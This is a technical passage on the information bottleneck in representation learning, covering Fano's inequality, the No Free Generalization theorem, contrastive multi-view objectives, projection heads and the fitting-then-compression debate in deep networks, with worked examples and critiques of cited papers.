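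Another representation with the same 4.32 bits reaches the 23% error rate in Fano's bound. It names the correct class 77% of the time and otherwise names one of the other 99 classes at random. Given this noisy name, one class has a probability of 77% and the other 99 share the rest equally. Given the group, five classes are equally likely. Both distributions have an entropy of 2.32 bits, but the best guess is right 77% of the time with the noisy name and 20% of the time with the group. Fano's inequality uses only the number of missing bits, so it has to allow for the more favourable distribution. The group is better for narrowing the answer to five candidates, because its five classes always include the right one, whereas the five likeliest classes under the noisy name include it only 78% of the time.

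To get the true figure, one has to use the fact that Z reveals the group and nothing else. Within a group there are five classes and Z holds no information about which is correct, so the inequality becomes

h(Pₑ) + 2Pₑ ≥ log₂ 5 = 2.32

The left-hand side has a maximum of 2.32, reached only at Pₑ = 0.8, so the error is exactly 80%. The conditional version that Scarlett and Cevher give for such cases also replaces h(Pₑ) by 1 bit, and here its lower bound on the error is only (2.32 − 1)/2 = 66%.

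Scarlett and Cevher warn that the simplified form is useless for two-valued labels. The full form then reduces to h(Pₑ) ≥ H(Y′|Z). For the label "is a circle or red", H(Y′|Z) is 0.61 bits, so the error must be at least 15%, which is close to the true 19%.

Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to extend label blindness to targets that are nearly independent of the later label. If the target shared half a bit with the CIFAR-100 classes, for example, any classifier predicting the class from a minimal sufficient Z would be wrong at least 83% of the time. The inequality is most useful when the shared information is this small, because it gives only a minimum error. Even a large amount of shared information doesn't guarantee accurate prediction, as the groups show.

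### No free generalization

Z contains no information about some labels, and choosing a different target cannot give a minimal representation that serves every later use. Federici and colleagues prove this with a theorem they call No Free Generalization. If a representation Z′ contains less information about the input than another representation Z does, there is a label about which Z contains some information and Z′ contains none. Taking Z to be the whole input shows that, for any representation that discards information about a discrete input, there is a label that can be predicted from the input but not at all from the representation.

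For example, CIFAR-100 divides its classes into groups of five. Let Y′ be the position of a photograph's class in an alphabetical list of its group, from 1 to 5. All five positions occur equally often in every group, so knowing the group does not help predict Y′. The photograph determines Y′, and Y′ and the group together determine the class.

The general proof builds a label in the same way. Achille and Soatto's construction X = f(Y,N), with Z′ in place of the target, supplies a Y′ with

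I(Z′;Y′) = 0 and X = f(Z′,Y′)

Since Z′ and Y′ together determine the input, they hold at least as much information about Z as the input does, and the chain rule gives

I(X;Z) ≤ I(Z′,Y′;Z) = I(Y′;Z) + I(Z′;Z|Y′)

The last term is at most I(X;Z′), because Z′ is connected to everything else only through the input. Therefore

I(Y′;Z) ≥ I(X;Z) − I(X;Z′) > 0

The label that defeats Z′ is thus a sizeable one, about which Z holds at least as many bits as separate the two representations.

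Federici and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, because it covers representations that add random noise. Let the input be a fair bit, and let Z′ be a copy that is flipped with probability 0.1, which loses almost half of the information. Suppose a label equals 1 with probability a when the input is 0 and b when it is 1. Given Z′ = 0, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.9a + 0.1b, and given Z′ = 1 it is 0.1a + 0.9b. These are equal only if a = b, so any label that depends on the input at all is partly predictable from Z′. The label constructed in the proof records whether the flip happened, so it depends on the encoder's noise and violates the requirement that Z′ be connected to the label only through the input.

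The exact condition comes from research on how to publish information about data without revealing a secret. Applied to representations, *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) shows that a label can depend on the input yet be independent of Z′ if and only if the lists of probabilities p(z|x), one for each input x, are linearly dependent. This holds when Z′ is a fixed function that merges two inputs, because their lists are identical. It also holds whenever there are more inputs than values of Z′, and for every minimiser of the bottleneck loss if two inputs share a posterior. For a two-valued input, *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (2015) notes that the condition holds only if Z′ is independent of the input. Rassouli and Gündüz add that it fails for a Gaussian variable and any correlated Gaussian copy of it, so such a representation keeps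 some information about every label that depends on the input.

A more serious objection to the theorem is that nobody may want to predict the label. Position 1 in the alphabetical lists covers bears, beds, bees and bicycles, and a classifier for that group has no obvious use. The theorem applies equally to a representation that discards only the camera's sensor noise and so fails only on labels about that noise. It therefore gives no reason to prefer one representation to another.

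The objection has limits, though, because Z can also lack information about ordinary labels. If a zoologist uses the same Z to sort photographs of large carnivores by species, Z holds nothing about the species, since the group is constant in those photographs. The objection also carries less weight for the detectors that Yang and colleagues study, which must reject inputs with labels that nobody anticipated. They infer from the theorem that no detector trained without labels can work in general. The theorem does rule out a universal guarantee, but whether a detector will miss a particular new disease depends on how much information the disease shares with the surrogate target, which the theorem does not determine.

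Federici and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that one cannot safely discard information without some assumption about the later label. They assume that a second view of the same object contains the same information about the label.

### Several targets at once

The obvious way to lose less is to train on more than one target. If the targets Y₁, …, Yₖ are all deterministic, a Z that is sufficient for each of them determines each of them, and so determines the whole list. It must store at least the joint entropy H(Y₁,…,Yₖ), and a minimal one stores exactly that. For two targets,

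H(Y₁,Y₂) = H(Y₁) + H(Y₂|Y₁)

so an additional target helps only by what the others leave open. Adding "man-made or natural" to the groups of CIFAR-100 adds nothing, because each group is wholly one or the other. A yes-or-no target adds at most 1 bit. Naming the class within a group of five would take at least three such targets, since two yes-or-no answers distinguish at most four cases.

A representation that is sufficient for two targets can also predict a label that a minimal sufficient representation for either target alone cannot. Suppose the first target is the shape and the second is the sum of the shape and colour numbers modulo 4. Each target is independent of colour, so a minimal sufficient representation for either one contains no information about colour. A representation that is sufficient for both contains all 4 bits of the input, including the colour.

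When targets are noisy, a representation can be sufficient for each target separately but not for the pair. The following exclusive-or example is similar to one that Federici and colleagues use to make a different point. Suppose a text begins with one of two equally likely instructions: flip a coin and write the result twice, or flip a coin and write the result followed by its opposite. The input is the instruction, and the targets are the two words that follow. Each word is equally likely to be heads or tails under either instruction, so an empty representation is sufficient for each word separately. But the two words together reveal the instruction, so a representation that is sufficient for the pair has to store it, which takes 1 bit.

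The difficulty arises because the two words share the same coin flip. If the noise in the two targets is independent given the input, the posterior for the pair is the product of the two posteriors, so a Z that is sufficient for each target is also sufficient for the pair.

### The next word as a target

Language models learn from targets of this kind. At each position in a text, they predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, from everything before it. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) defines a statistic of the preceding text as predictive sufficient when it determines the distribution of the next token, and stresses that this is weaker than sufficiency for the whole future. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) also uses the next token as the target in its bottleneck loss. Immediately after the coin-flip instruction, a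 summary that omits the instruction is sufficient for predicting the next token, but one word later the model needs the instruction.

Training, however, adds up the loss over all positions. The product of the next-token probabilities is the probability of the whole text, so, as *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows, the next-token loss times the length of the document equals the document's negative log-likelihood. A model that ignores the coin-flip instruction has no extra loss on the first word but one extra bit of loss on the second. Because the loss is summed over the document, the effective target is all of the text to come.

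A minimal sufficient representation for predicting the rest of a text omits a feature of what came before only if the distribution over possible continuations is independent of that feature. Few features meet this condition, since the subject, the language, the author's mood and the date all change the odds of some later word. Exact sufficiency would preserve all of these effects, but a finite β removes the weakest. A later label that strongly influences the text should therefore still be predictable from the representation, but one that barely affects it may not be.

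*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) investigates how a network comes to store features that do not help predict the next token. It separates three sources of the training signal for the state at a given position. The first is the loss on the next token. The second is the loss at later positions, which reaches the state because the network can use that state at later positions. The third arises because the same weights compute the states at all positions, so a feature useful at one position also appears at others.

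Linear classifiers could read the board from the internal states of a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. They could still read squares that made no difference to the next legal moves, but less accurately than squares that did, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The next-token loss had no detectable influence on how the network learned the irrelevant squares, while the other two sources of training signal did. In small models trained on children's stories, blocking the signal from later positions raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but hardly affected simple syntax, such as parts of speech.

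The posterior for the next few tokens can hold much information about the past. A language model's output is its estimate of T* for the next token. Nazir and Finlayson (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, reconstructed hidden prompts from these outputs over several steps, and in one case raised the share of prompts recovered exactly from 17% to 60%. Some of that information may come from the model's errors, since its estimate can vary where the true posterior doesn't.

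In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three models that take both images and text, and asked for a one-word answer on whether each picture contained a certain object. Linear classifiers could read almost everything about the scene from the models' internal states with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of objects that the question did not mention. The output scores for "yes" and "no" mostly held information that changes the answer, such as how much noise had corrupted the image. That fits the theory of noisy targets, under which a representation has to keep whatever determines how confident the answer should be. The researchers could also read the object's size and material, which the answer didn't require, from a larger set of the highest output scores.

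The internal states keep far more information than the answer alone requires. But the same model must also be able to answer follow-up questions about any other part of the picture, and Fedzechkina and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck's target for a general-purpose model remains unclear. If the target includes every question a user might ask, the minimal representation has to keep almost the whole scene.

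Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in a standard language model with random initial weights, different prompts lead to different internal states at the last token with probability one after any finite number of gradient steps. They also compared states from six models in billions of tests and found no two prompts with the same state. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the states at all positions of a layer. In the strict sense, then, the network discards nothing, so I(X;Z) = H(X) and No Free Generalization does not apply to it. The proof does not cover deliberate rounding of the numbers inside the network.

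Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, nevertheless report that language models compress. They followed a model with 7 billion parameters through training and estimated how much information its states held about the preceding and following text. Both amounts rose at first, and then the information about the preceding text fell towards the line where the two are equal, I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y). Smaller models compressed less well late in training. Across six families of models, those closer to the line did better on six benchmarks.

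The two results are compatible because they come from measurements at different resolutions. Nikolaou and colleagues count any difference between two states, however small. Conklin and colleagues reduce each state to its direction, assign it softly to a set of random reference directions, and describe the context usually by one token and never by more than four. This loses fine distinctions between states, as well as distinctions between long contexts. The exact states can therefore contain information about a label that the coarse estimate misses.

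Closeness to Conklin and colleagues' line also doesn't show that a representation is minimal sufficient. An empty representation lies on the line, and so does any other with no superfluous information, however little it holds about the target. They acknowledge in a footnote that the true information bottleneck curve can lie below the line. For noisy targets, such as the next token, the minimal sufficient representation usually lies below it too. With the posteriors 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, its ratio of I(Z;Y) to I(X;Z), which they use to measure optimality, is 0.27/1.5, or 0.18.

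## When the target is another view of the same data

In text, the next word can serve as the target. For images, two altered copies of a photograph can serve as surrogate targets for each other, as in SimCLR, by Chen and colleagues. Such methods are called contrastive learning. The copies are the two views, v₁ and v₂, which an encoder turns into representations Z₁ and Z₂. The earlier definitions apply with v₁ as the input and v₂ as the target, so Z₁ is sufficient if I(Z₁;v₂) = I(v₁;v₂).

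### Picking the partner out of a crowd

A function h scores how well two views match, usually by the similarity of their representations. With K candidates, of which one is the true partner, the loss is

L = −E log₂ [exp h(v₁,v₂) / Σⱼ exp h(v₁,v₂ⱼ)]

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, use the fact that a low loss certifies shared information:

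I(v₁;v₂) ≥ log₂ K − L

At its default batch size, SimCLR compares each view with 8,191 candidates, so its loss can establish a lower bound of at most 13 bits on the information the two views share. If the representation kept 20 evenly distributed bits that survive the alterations, the chance that any of the other copies matched by accident would be below 1 in 100, and the loss would be close to zero. Two views of a photograph may share far more than 20 bits, so a very low loss does not guarantee that the representation is sufficient.

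The ideal objective, maximising I(Z₁;Z₂), does not penalise extra bits. Federici and colleagues point out that an encoder that keeps its whole input also maximises it. Any pressure towards minimality must come from an added penalty or from details such as the similarity score, which falls when the two representations differ.

Suppose each view of the sixteen coloured shapes keeps the shape but replaces the colour with one of the four at random. The views then share 2 bits, the shape. The distribution of v₂ given v₁ depends only on the shape in v₁, so the posterior map T* sends v₁ to its shape, and a minimal sufficient Z₁ is the shape. The encoder's output therefore can't be used to predict colour better than chance, even for unaltered objects. If the recolouring instead chooses at random between red and yellow for warm objects and between green and blue for cool ones, the views share 3 bits,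 and a minimal sufficient representation also keeps whether the colour is warm or cool. The choice of alterations determines what the representation keeps, as the choice of labels does when the target is a label.

### When discarding what the views do not share costs nothing

Federici and colleagues call two views mutually redundant for a label Y′ if neither adds anything about the label once one has the other:

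I(v₁;Y′|v₂) = 0 and I(v₂;Y′|v₁) = 0

Under this condition, any Z₁ that is sufficient for v₂ predicts Y′ as well as both views together do. The proof rests on an inequality that holds for all views, redundant or not:

I(v₁;Y′|Z₁) ≤ I(v₁;v₂|Z₁) + I(v₁;Y′|v₂)

The information about the label Y′ that Z₁ loses from v₁ is I(v₁;Y′|Z₁). By the chain rule, it is at most I(v₁;v₂|Z₁) + I(v₁;Y′|Z₁,v₂). The second term is at most I(v₁;Y′|v₂), because Z₁ is computed from v₁ alone. Sufficiency of Z₁ for v₂ makes the first term zero, and redundancy of v₁ given v₂ makes the second zero. The encoder can therefore discard everything that v₁ does not share with v₂ without losing any information about the label.

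The No Free Generalization theorem shows that some assumption about the later label is unavoidable, and redundancy is one such assumption. But redundancy alone does not guarantee that the views contain any information about the label. With fully random recolouring, neither view contains any information about the object's original colour, so the views are mutually redundant for it. The corollary then guarantees only that Z₁ predicts the colour as well as the two views together do, and they cannot predict it at all. For altered images, Federici and colleagues therefore also require each view to keep all the image's information about the label. Engineers can check this only if they know something about the label, for instance that small rotations do not turn one digit into another.

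### The Multi-View Information Bottleneck

The information bottleneck loss with v₂ as the target is I(v₁;Z₁) − βI(Z₁;v₂). Splitting the first term into its predictive and superfluous parts turns this into

I(Z₁;v₁|v₂) − (β − 1) I(Z₁;v₂)

A network cannot compute either term directly. The superfluous term is the average divergence between the encoder's output for v₁ and the distribution of Z₁ that someone who had seen only v₂ would expect. Federici and colleagues replace that expectation with the encoder's output for v₂, which can only raise the term, and they replace I(Z₁;v₂) with I(Z₁;Z₂), which can only be smaller. Averaging over the two views gives the Multi-View Information Bottleneck loss:

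L = −I(Z₁;Z₂) + γ D(p(Z₁|v₁), p(Z₂|v₂))

Here D is the mean of the divergences in the two directions. The paper writes β for γ, but a larger γ discards more, which is the opposite of the effect of a larger β in the convention used here. The two are related by γ = 1/(β − 1), so γ = 1 corresponds to β = 2, and γ = 0.001 to β = 1,001.

Their clearest result comes from MNIST. They made views of each digit with small shifts, rotations, shears, changes of scale and random corruption of pixels, trained the encoder without labels, and fitted a logistic regression to the frozen representation. With γ = 1, the representation stored an estimated 3.5 bits, close to the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits. Accuracy was 97.1% with one labelled example per digit and only 97.8% with all 60,000 labels. Without the penalty, the representation stored about 16 bits, and accuracy was 54.0% with one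 label per digit and 95.9% with all the labels. Two altered copies of the same handwritten 7 also usually have similar stroke thickness, but a 3.5-bit representation that identifies the digit has almost no room for that information. The penalised representation was therefore not sufficient for the other view, though it kept the information needed for the classification test.

On Sketchy, a dataset for finding photographs from a drawing, the method reached a mean average precision of 0.856, against 0.810 for the best earlier system, though an earlier system had better precision among the first 200 results (0.866 against 0.848). The method still relied on labels to pair the data. To guarantee redundancy, Federici and colleagues matched each photograph with a random sketch of the same class, so the two views shared only their class.

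The MIR-Flickr experiment paired photographs with their users' tags, and these two views are only roughly redundant. For example, one photograph labelled with clouds and sky has tags about colours and a building but none about the sky. Setting γ = 1 greatly improved accuracy when few labels were available and slightly reduced it when all of them were. Information found in only one view hinders a classifier trained on ten examples, but some of it becomes useful when there are ten thousand.

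### The bits that only one view holds

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, start from the opposite assumption, that the unshared information matters. A video and its soundtrack may share enough to identify a person but not enough to track an object. Their main theorem gives the price for a minimal sufficient Z₁:

I(Z₁;Y′) = I(v₁;Y′) − I(v₁;Y′|v₂)

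Suppose v₁ is one of the coloured shapes and v₂ is a caption that names only the shape. A minimal sufficient Z₁ then keeps only the shape. If the later label Y′ is the colour, I(v₁;Y′|v₂) is 2 bits, and Z₁ contains none of them, as the theorem predicts.

The proof relies on the premise that a minimal sufficient representation holds only shared information, I(Z₁;v₁|v₂) = 0, which Wang and colleagues introduce with the words "it is usually assumed". This premise does not follow from their definition of minimality as the least I(Z₁;v₁). The superfluous information in a minimal sufficient representation is H(T*|v₂), where T* is now the posterior map of v₂ given v₁. It is zero only if v₂ also determines T*. The caption meets this condition because it names the shape, and fully random recolouring meets it too.

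A small change to the recolouring breaks this result. Each view now keeps the object's original colour half of the time and otherwise takes one of the four colours at random. If v₁ is red, v₂ is red with probability 44% and each other colour with probability 19%. Because the colour of v₁ now affects the probabilities for v₂, each of the sixteen possible views has its own posterior, and a sufficient Z₁ has to store all 4 bits. The views share only 2.12 bits, 2 for the shape and 0.12 for the colour. The other 1.88 bits are superfluous, but no sufficient representation can discard them.

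The theorem then gives the wrong answer. One view carries 0.45 bits about the original colour, and I(v₁;Y′|v₂) is 0.33 bits, so by the formula a minimal sufficient Z₁ should keep 0.12 bits. Z₁ actually stores the whole view, so it keeps all 0.45 bits. The same usually happens with two crops of one photograph, because almost anything visible in one crop changes the probabilities of what the other contains.

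Part of the argument holds without the premise. The inequality in the proof of the redundancy result shows that a sufficient Z₁ loses at most I(v₁;Y′|v₂) bits about any label Y′. This bound is the quantity in the theorem, and the caption example reaches it. Every sufficient representation determines T*, so a minimal one can never do better than another sufficient one on a later label. This result is stronger than the classification theorem in the same paper, which compares only upper bounds on the two error rates.

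The conclusion is also closer to the truth when the loss uses a penalty, which doesn't require exact sufficiency. In the half-random example, storing the full colour takes 2 bits and adds 0.12 bits about the other view, so it beats dropping the colour only when β exceeds about 17. At moderate β the representation therefore loses most or all of the colour, roughly as Wang and colleagues suppose.

Later work has kept the premise. In *MEASURE*, a paper on classifying sleep stages from brain recordings, Jo, Yoon and colleagues (2025) define a minimal sufficient representation by I(Z₁;v₁|v₂) = 0. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes minimality as eliminating view-specific information by minimising this quantity. It can always be minimised, but reducing it to zero without losing sufficiency requires the special condition on T*.

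### Putting information back

Wang and colleagues add I(Z₁;v₁) and I(Z₂;v₂) to the objective that the network maximises, the reverse of a bottleneck penalty, to recover information that the views do not share. In one version, they train a decoder to reconstruct each view from its representation. In the other, they add Gaussian noise to the representation and maximise a lower bound on the information, which amounts to pushing the representations of different images apart.

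They tested both on three methods. BYOL trains one network to predict another network's representation of the other view, without needing many other images for comparison. Barlow Twins makes each coordinate of the representation agree across the two views while keeping different coordinates uncorrelated. In each case they trained a standard network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, froze it, and fitted linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 and other datasets. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent.

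| Method | Added term | CIFAR-10 | Textures | Flowers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | none | 85.76 | 29.52 | 42.81 | 92.41 |
| SimCLR | reconstruction | 85.78 | 33.67 | 54.16 | 95.84 |
| SimCLR | noise | 85.45 | 34.52 | 54.10 | 94.96 |
| BYOL | none | 85.64 | 31.22 | 40.90 | 92.17 |
| BYOL | reconstruction | 85.80 | 34.73 | 48.75 | 94.19 |
| BYOL | noise | 85.28 | 33.99 | 54.10 | 95.09 |
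| Barlow Twins | none | 86.85 | 28.56 | 35.91 | 88.50 |
| Barlow Twins | reconstruction | 86.91 | 28.97 | 38.94 | 90.92 |
| Barlow Twins | noise | 86.38 | 29.54 | 41.44 | 92.76 |

Accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10 but rose on the other datasets, most of all on flowers. The gains shrink with better training data. For a larger network trained with SimCLR on ImageNet, reconstruction added about one point on most of the other datasets and 3.7 points on CIFAR-100. Too large a weight on the added term reduced accuracy again.

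This pattern fits the view that the ordinary methods discard information needed to classify flowers but not CIFAR-10 images. Training for longer also lowered SimCLR's average accuracy on the other datasets, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the representation moving closer to the minimal one. The same additions helped in ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10 labels, where the noise version raised accuracy on flowers from 46.14% to 53.15% and changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.1 points. However, none of these experiments measured I(Z₁;v₁). A network without noise can already keep all the information in its input, so the added terms may mostly change how easily a linear classifier can use it.

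Their direct test of minimality is weaker still. They added two published penalties that remove unshared information, one of them from the Multi-View Information Bottleneck, and SimCLR's accuracies changed by less than a point in nearly every case. They conclude that the representation was already approximately minimal. But in their implementation both penalties amount to the squared distance between the two views' representations, which SimCLR's loss already reduces, and they chose the penalty's weight by accuracy on CIFAR-10. Such a penalty would have little effect even on a representation far from minimal.

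### Choosing the views

If the views decide what the representation keeps, one can choose them for the task. Tian and colleagues assume minimal sufficient encoders and a known label Y′, and prove that the best views share as little as possible while each still holds everything the image tells about the label:

minimise I(v₁;v₂) subject to I(v₁;Y′) = I(v₂;Y′) = I(X;Y′)

I(X;Y′) is the information the input X carries about the label Y′. If the views share less than this, the representation misses some of what is needed to predict the label, and if they share more, it carries extra detail that may hurt generalisation. No pair of views is best for every label. For example, views that don't share the time of day work well for training an object classifier but not for training a classifier of the time of day.

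To look for the optimum, Tian and colleagues cut two 64-pixel patches from the same photograph and varied the diagonal offset between them from 64 to 384 pixels. As the patches moved apart, the estimated shared information fell, while accuracy on two object datasets rose, peaked at an offset of 128 pixels, and then fell. When they split images into colour channels instead, they saw only the rising half of the curve. They then strengthened the usual augmentations, and a linear classifier on ResNet-50 reached 73.0% accuracy on ImageNet, against 69.3% for SimCLR with the same network.

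However, the amount of information the views share does not reliably indicate how much an exactly sufficient representation keeps. In the colour example, suppose each view takes a random colour with some probability. As this probability rises from 0 towards 1, the shared information falls from 4 bits to little more than 2, but a minimal sufficient representation stores all 4 bits until the probability reaches 1. With a finite β, the representation loses colour gradually, which is closer to the smooth curves that Tian and colleagues measured.

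### Do these methods reach minimality?

Recent papers dispute the claim that contrastive training produces nearly minimal representations. Jo and colleagues argue that it achieves sufficiency at best and keeps information the views don't share. This is a problem in their application because brain recordings differ with age and health, and a model that encodes a person's identity does badly on new sleepers. They therefore add a term that discourages recordings from the same person from clustering together, apply it at several layers of the encoder, and report better results than earlier methods on two sleep datasets. They also prove that, among sufficient representations, a minimal one holds the least information about the person, even without their strict definition of minimality.

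This advice is the reverse of what Wang and colleagues recommend, but both can be right, because a sleeper's identity is irrelevant to classifying sleep stages, whereas the petal colours that random recolouring hides help identify a flower's species. *Minimal Semantic Sufficiency Meets Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (2025) adds that even a truly minimal representation for the other view may hold information irrelevant to the task, especially when the training images come in several styles. If both views of a drawing are in pencil, they share that style, so the encoder has to keep it.

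### The layers that engineers throw away

Most of these methods apply the loss to the output of a projection head, a small network after the encoder. This head makes up the last layers that Chen and colleagues discarded. Engineers drop it and use the encoder's output because that output does better on later tasks.

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, analyse the head in information terms. Write E for the encoder's output and P for the head's. Their lower bound on what the encoder holds about a later label is

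I(E;Y′) ≥ I(v₂;Y′) − [I(E;P) − I(E;v₂)]

The bound does not support the design rule they draw from it, that a head which passes on less of E leaves the encoder with more information about the label. They assume that the label, E, P and the target v₂ form a Markov chain, so the bracket is never negative and the right side never exceeds I(v₂;Y′). The data processing inequality, applied to the same chain, already guarantees that I(E;Y′) ≥ I(v₂;Y′), so shrinking the bracket can at best make the bound match this guarantee. Their upper bound, I(E;Y′) ≤ I(P;Y′) + H(E|P), allows the encoder to hold more information about the label when the head discards more, but does not guarantee that it will.

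Their experiments are better evidence than the theorems. They narrowed the head by penalizing an estimate of I(E;P), by rounding the head's outputs to a few levels, or by letting only a few of its units be active at once. All three methods improved the encoder's accuracy on all three datasets they tried. The last method raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 58.12% to 61.99% for SimCLR and from 64.16% to 68.15% for Barlow Twins, while gains on CIFAR-10 were about a point or less. Narrowing the head beyond a certain point lowered accuracy.

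*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) suggests that the head may let the encoder keep information that the final output has to ignore. Suppose someone wants to classify cat breeds by coat colour, but the alterations include random changes of colour. The loss requires a final output that ignores colour, and without a head the encoder itself would have to discard it. A head can discard the colour instead, so the encoder can keep it. Chaudhry proves that a head whose output does not respond to an alteration loses the encoder's information about the alteration's strength. The theorem assumes that the encoder's output still varies with the alteration, so whether this holds after training has to be measured.

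Chaudhry measured the projection head's effect after 50 epochs of SimCLR on CIFAR-10. The head shrank the spread among rotated copies of an image about 22-fold, even though its output had 2,048 numbers and the encoder's only 512. A linear classifier identified 52.27% of the objects correctly from the encoder's output and 37.55% from the head's. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network raised accuracy by 3.2 points on the encoder's output and 6.0 on the head's, so part of what the linear classifier missed after the head was still there but harder to extract.

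The invariance predicted by the theory thus appears mainly at the head's output, and even there it is incomplete. Heads also differ in how they affect the representation's dimensionality. Among publicly released models, Chaudhry found that the head of DINO, which trains one network to match another's output, compresses the representation into fewer dimensions, while the head of VICReg, whose loss penalises correlated coordinates, spreads it over more.

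## What trained networks keep in practice

Contrastive losses reward similar representations of two views of an image, whereas ordinary training on labels rewards only good predictions. Once a network's representation contains all the input's information about the target, discarding the rest of the input does not improve its predictions. If networks trained on labels still approach minimal sufficiency, the cause must be the architecture, the training algorithm or the geometry that the loss favours.

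### Fitting, then compression

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) argued that ordinary training compresses. They trained small networks on an artificial task with 12-bit inputs. There were only 4,096 possible inputs, so they could calculate the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples. The label was binary and slightly noisy, with I(X;Y) about 0.99 bits. Its probability depended only on which of 64 groups an input belonged to, so a minimal sufficient representation needs at most 6 bits of information about the 12-bit input.

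The networks had up to seven layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each hidden unit applied tanh, an S-shaped function whose output lies between −1 and 1. To measure I(X;Z), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins and used the list of a layer's bin numbers as Z. They then plotted I(X;Z) against I(Z;Y) for every layer throughout training, in a plot known as the information plane.

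Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that the layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input during the much longer remainder of training. They called these the fitting and compression phases. They also found that the trained layers lay close to the information curve, each at the point for a different β, and concluded that deep learning finds approximate minimal sufficient statistics.

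Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on small random batches of data. Once the error is small, the gradients' variation between batches is larger than their average, so the weights drift at random. They believed that this compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit. But when they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also removed information about the label.

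### The role of the activation function

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced the compression phase with the original code, but it disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, yet the networks generalised well.

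A single unit shows why. Suppose it computes tanh(wx) from a Gaussian input x, and we record which of 30 bins the output falls into. When the weight w is tiny, all outputs fall into the bins around zero. As w grows, they spread over more bins, and the measured information rises towards its maximum of log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. When w is very large, almost every output is close to −1 or 1, so nearly all fall into two bins and the measured information drops to about 1 bit. With ReLU, half of the outputs are zero and the other half spread out further as w grows, so the measured information keeps rising. Networks usually start with small weights that grow during training, which is enough to produce both phases with tanh.

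Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in the training updates causes compression and whether compression improves generalisation. Tanh networks compressed just as much when each update used the whole training set, which removes the randomness. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while they overfitted. Linear networks, which have no activation function, did not compress, and some generalised well while others overfitted badly.

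One of their experiments relates closely to the theory of nuisances. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the target and 70 were irrelevant. The layer's total information about the input, I(X;Z), never fell. Its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while its information about the other 30 was still growing. A network can lose information about nuisances without a drop in I(X;Z), and a graph of I(X;Z) alone would not show this.

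### Why the exact quantity does not move

Saxe and colleagues needed bins or added noise for all these measurements because the exact I(X;Z) is useless for a network without randomness. Suppose X is a number between 0 and 1 with unlimited decimal places, and Z = tanh(X). Z determines every decimal place of X, so I(X;Z) is infinite. It is still infinite for tanh(0.001X), although the outputs lie within a thousandth of each other. In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved the general result that gradient descent cannot minimise the exact bottleneck loss of a network without randomness.

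If the input can take only finitely many values, I(X;Z) is finite but usually constant. For all but a negligible set of weights, a tanh layer gives different outputs to different inputs, so I(X;Z) = H(X). In the task with 4,096 inputs, this is 12 bits in every layer, even one with two units, before, during and after training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues recomputed the binned estimates for that task with smaller and smaller bins in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), and the curves flattened out at 12 bits.

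ReLU layers are an exception because they can map several inputs to the same output when the inputs' weighted sums are negative at every unit. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) note in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that the bottleneck loss is then piecewise constant.

If the input determines a yes-or-no label, a minimal sufficient representation of that label stores at most 1 bit. A tanh layer that stores 12 bits is therefore not minimal, however long it trains. Training changes how much of the information survives rounding, and that amount depends on the choice of rounding. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the function of a linear network unchanged. But if noise of a fixed size is added to the layer to make the information finite, this rescaling can raise the estimate by up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits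 per unit. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of such networks, which generalise identically but differ in measured information.

### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues added a little Gaussian noise to every hidden unit's output during both training and use, which makes I(X;Z) finite and meaningful. On MNIST, networks with noise of standard deviation 0.1 averaged 51 errors, against 50 for networks without noise, and the two had similar internal representations. With a standard deviation of 0.5, errors rose to 2,200.

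In a noisy layer, I(X;Z) is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that remain distinguishable despite the noise. Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate this with one tanh unit and four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only 3 belongs to the second class. If the outputs are far apart, the unit carries 2 bits. If the weights grow until the first three outputs are all close to −1 and the fourth is close to 1, the noise makes the first three indistinguishable. The unit then carries only 0.81 bits, the entropy of the label, so this unit's clustered representation is nearly minimal sufficient.

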